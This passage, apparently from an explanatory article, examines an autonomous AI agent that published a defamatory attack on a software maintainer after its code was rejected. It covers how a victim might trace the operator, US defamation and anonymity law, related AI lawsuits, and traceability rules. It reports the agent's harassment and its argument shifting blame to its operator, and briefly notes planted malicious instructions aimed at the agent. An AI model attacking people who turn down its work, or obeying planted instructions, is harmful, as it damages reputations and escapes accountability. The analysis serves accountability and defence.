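The 75% covers both the case where the operator wrote a combative persona file and the case where the agent made the file more combative through its own edits. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a" suggest that a person wrote some lines, while other lines look like a model's work. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably a mixture of the two.

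Earlier versions of the file and the operator's messages could settle most of this, but they may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice on the agent's GitHub profile that the operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history before then. If he had sued, a judge might have penalised the operator for destroying evidence, though the harshest penalties generally require proof that the person meant to keep the evidence from the other side.

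### How to trace an operator

Suppose an unknown agent publishes a post claiming that Ines, the maintainer of the date library, took money to put spyware in it. She could investigate as follows:

1. **Preserve the record.** Ines saves the post and every related comment, with their addresses and times, and asks a public web archive to make its own copy. If the website's code is public, she copies the whole repository, because its history may include earlier versions of the post. She notes the account's numeric ID as well as its username, which the operator can change. GitHub's notification emails may contain comments that the agent has since deleted. She also records who repeats the claim, since she may have to prove harm later.
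2. **Reconstruct the activity.** She lists the account's public actions in order and looks for long sessions, regular intervals and changes in behaviour. She should do this soon, because GitHub's own activity feed covers only recent weeks, although independent archives go back further. Git also records a time zone with each commit, but a rented server often uses universal time and anyone can change the setting.
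3. **Look for the operator.** She checks the profile, the website and the commit email addresses, then asks publicly for the operator to get in touch. If somebody does, she asks for proof that they control the account.
4. **Report the account to the platform.** Ines quotes the false statement and explains why it is false. She asks GitHub to stop the account from posting and to keep its records. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete crabby-rathbun, so that the public could still see what had happened.
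5. **See a lawyer about the account records.** In many American states the deadline for a defamation claim is only a year after publication, and companies may delete their logs much sooner.

The second step can mislead an investigator about where the operator lives. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so he concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were awake. Ines would do better to look at activity the agent started itself, such as new pull requests, though even that may reveal only the agent's schedule.

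Technical clues in an agent's posts are usually just as vague. In the matplotlib case, the agent's log shows a program in a folder that the Homebrew installer normally uses on Linux. This is consistent with the operator's later description of a virtual machine, but also with a huge number of other computers.

For the third step, Shambaugh proposed a test in which the person claiming to be the operator would send him a unique key, such as a long random string, and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A stranger couldn't post it from the account. The claimant could remain anonymous.

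When the account belongs to an agent, a stranger might pass the test by persuading the agent to post the key. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog reported that people were already leaving many malicious instructions for this agent on GitHub. Ines could make the test harder by also asking the claimant to stop the agent for a particular hour. Passing would still show only that the claimant controls the account now, since they might have bought or stolen it after the attack.

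The operator's statement passed a similar test, because whoever posted it could publish on the agent's blog, but that doesn't show that a person wrote it. Shambaugh noticed spelling errors and curly apostrophes, which the agent's posts didn't have, and suspected that someone had copied the text from a word processor. These are reasonable evidence of a human author, but an agent could easily produce both.

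### What each company could have known

Several companies probably held part of the answer, although none of them has published its records:

| Who | What it could have known | What it probably couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, which also hosted the agent's website | The account's email address, the internet addresses that connected to it, and every post and change | The operator's private messages, and which model wrote the attack |
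| The company that rented out the server | The customer's payment details and the server's internet address | What the agent was doing, unless the company inspected the machine |
| Each model provider | The customer's account, and the text sent to and from its own model | Work that the agent did with other companies' models |
| The operator | The full set of messages and all versions of the persona file | Nothing relevant, until the operator deleted the machine |

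GitHub could have helped identify the operator but probably couldn't have said whether they ordered the attack. The provider whose model wrote the post may have had better evidence about whether the operator ordered it than about who the operator was. It had probably also received that day's version of the persona file, and perhaps the operator's latest instructions.

Shambaugh could not have known which provider to ask. The operator said in their statement that they had switched between providers so that no single company had the full picture. If the agent used a model on the operator's own computer for that step, there was no provider to ask.

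### Who may be liable

In the United States, someone suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault and caused harm. The claim that Ines took money for spyware is clearly a statement of fact. Much of the attack on Shambaugh was speculation about his motives, which courts often treat as opinion. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but he would probably have had to base a lawsuit on its invented details.

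The fault requirement depends on who is suing. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person has to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Shambaugh gave interviews after the attack, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't make someone a public figure through their own defamation. A volunteer maintainer would therefore have a good argument for the negligence standard.

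An operator who never reads an agent's posts is hard to sue for defamation under the actual malice standard, because they can't doubt a statement they haven't seen. This gives operators a reason not to read the posts. Under the negligence standard, failing to read them can itself be negligent.

An operator who learns about a post and leaves it up may also face a claim. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court allowed a claim against a tavern owner over a defamatory message on a toilet wall, because a jury could find that he knew about it and left it there too long. Courts haven't settled how far this reasoning applies to websites. But crabby-rathbun's operator, by their own account, knew about the bad feedback, and the attack stayed up even after the agent apologised.

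A separate negligence claim would focus on how the operator ran the agent. The operator gave it a blog, told it to reply without asking, and used a persona file that encouraged it to push back. They had isolated it from their own data, so they evidently saw some risk to themselves. The operator would argue that few people in February 2026 expected a code-fixing agent to attack a maintainer. Courts are also reluctant to let people whose reputations were damaged avoid the limits on defamation claims by suing for negligence instead.

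*The bot that bit back* (2026), a post from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, similarly distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful ones. It suggests that the second may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say. That seems right for an operator who chose the persona and permissions but read none of the agent's output. But unless the law still requires proof of carelessness, operators could become liable for mistakes that reasonable precautions wouldn't have prevented.

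Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that their conduct didn't cause it. In Ines's case, the operator could argue that they had taken sensible precautions and that nobody could have expected the accusation. The law doesn't make operators automatically liable, so Ines would still have to prove her case.

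The agent itself made a version of the excuse on GitHub, arguing that an operator who corrects an agent only after it misbehaves bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. The operator who waits bears more responsibility, because giving no guidance until something goes wrong is careless.

Suing the companies involved would be harder. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms such as GitHub from liability for what their users post. Model providers are less clearly protected, but they can argue that the operator chose the persona and the task and decided to publish automatically.

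### Lawsuits over AI statements

No court appears to have ruled on a defamation claim over something an agent posted from its own account. Lawsuits over false statements by AI have instead targeted companies whose products gave false answers.

*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert) describes a case in which ChatGPT told the journalist Fred Riehl that somebody had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Nobody had made that accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 and lost in 2025 because Riehl hadn't believed the answer and Walters couldn't show that it had harmed him. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) calls these grounds relatively conventional and points to unresolved questions about publication and the effect of AI disclaimers. A blog post by an agent is different because strangers may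 read it without having seen any warning. Some readers of the attack on Shambaugh took the agent's side.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a case with stronger evidence of harm. Google's AI-written search summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court. The same month, a woman filed a class action against xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot had made sexualised images from her photographs.

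Unlike these plaintiffs, the next person an agent attacks may not know whom to sue. 404 Media's report on TomWikiAssist shows that crabby-rathbun isn't the only agent to have complained publicly after being rejected.

### Asking a court to unmask an operator

Ines could sue the operator as "John Doe", the name American courts use for an unidentified defendant, and ask the judge for permission to send GitHub a subpoena, a legal demand for its records. The judge may refuse, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech.

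Many courts use a test from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Applied to Ines, it has five parts:

1. She tries to notify the operator, including with a message where the accusation appeared, and allows time for a reply.
2. She gives the court the exact statements she is suing over.
3. The court checks that her complaint sets out a valid legal claim.
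4. She produces enough evidence for each part of the claim.
5. The court weighs the operator's right to speak anonymously against the strength of her case and her need for the name.

Dendrite, a software company, asked a court to help it identify someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The court refused because Dendrite hadn't shown that the posts had harmed it. Shambaugh could have had the same trouble unmasking the agent's operator, since he was well prepared and thought his quick response had prevented lasting damage.

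Other states use different tests. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the separate weighing of interests. It requires the plaintiff to offer enough evidence for the claim to go to trial, except on matters such as the speaker's state of mind, which is hard to prove without knowing who the speaker is.

The notice requirement works poorly if nobody supervises the agent. Ines could leave a message under the agent's post, and the agent could reply without telling anyone. She should also send notices to any email address she can find and ask GitHub to contact the account's owner.

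Autonomy also puts operators in an awkward position in the fifth part. They need to treat the post as theirs to argue that unmasking would burden their speech, but to avoid blame they would rather argue that they never asked for it or read it. Operators could reply that choosing an agent's persona is expressive, or that exposure would chill other things they publish. A judge might accept this, but the claim is weaker than it would be for someone who wrote the post themselves.

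Even if Ines wins, GitHub may have only a throwaway email address and a list of IP addresses. The IP addresses could lead to the company that rented out the server, but she would need a second subpoena to get its records. If the operator also gave that company a false name, or lives in another country, she could spend a lot of money without finding them. US privacy law also generally prevents platforms from disclosing the contents of private messages in response to a civil subpoena, so the records might identify the operator without revealing what they told the agent.

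### Should every agent be traceable?

Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, trace their ownership and make their operators liable, and he wants platforms to be responsible for enforcing them. He contrasts the agent crabby-rathbun with Ars Technica, which published fabricated quotations. Readers knew whom to blame, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility, but nobody could put similar pressure on crabby-rathbun's operator.

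His argument is strongest for agents that publish about named people. An operator who can't be found has little reason to check what an agent writes, while the person it attacks may spend days responding. Shambaugh could respond because he already understood OpenClaw and had time to write a rebuttal that day, but most people would be less prepared.

An operator can have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone might run an agent that analyses public contracts and publishes signs of corruption. If the government can look up who owns the agent, it can punish that person. A leaked ownership register would expose every operator listed in it, including the careful ones.

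Exposing an operator can also do more harm than the original offence. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt. Even accurate clues can fit many people. If a set of clues fits one developer in 50,000, and 10 million developers could have run the agent, about 200 people match. Someone who publicly names one of them on this evidence alone has a 0.5% chance of being right.

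The name on an account can make this worse. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the agent's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a crustacean zoologist who died in 1943. Somebody searching for "MJ Rathbun" could easily find a living person with the same name. TomWikiAssist named its alleged operator, but Wikipedia's editors couldn't tell whether the claim was true. In 2013, Reddit users searching for the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly accused a missing student, who turned out to have died.

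A better arrangement would be a delegation credential whose issuer reveals the operator's name only under a court order. The court would examine the evidence before the name was released, whereas an online crowd tends to examine it afterwards or not at all. But this would help only with operators who had enrolled for a credential.

A court order also takes too long to stop an agent in the middle of a three-day session. On the first day, Shambaugh needed someone to switch the agent off more than he needed its operator's name. Platforms could require each agent account to list a contact address that a person reads, and let the operator use a pseudonym. If nobody answered a serious complaint within a day, the platform could freeze the account and preserve its records. It would also have to freeze accounts whose operators answered but did nothing, since crabby-rathbun's operator has said they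 knew about the complaints and left the agent running.
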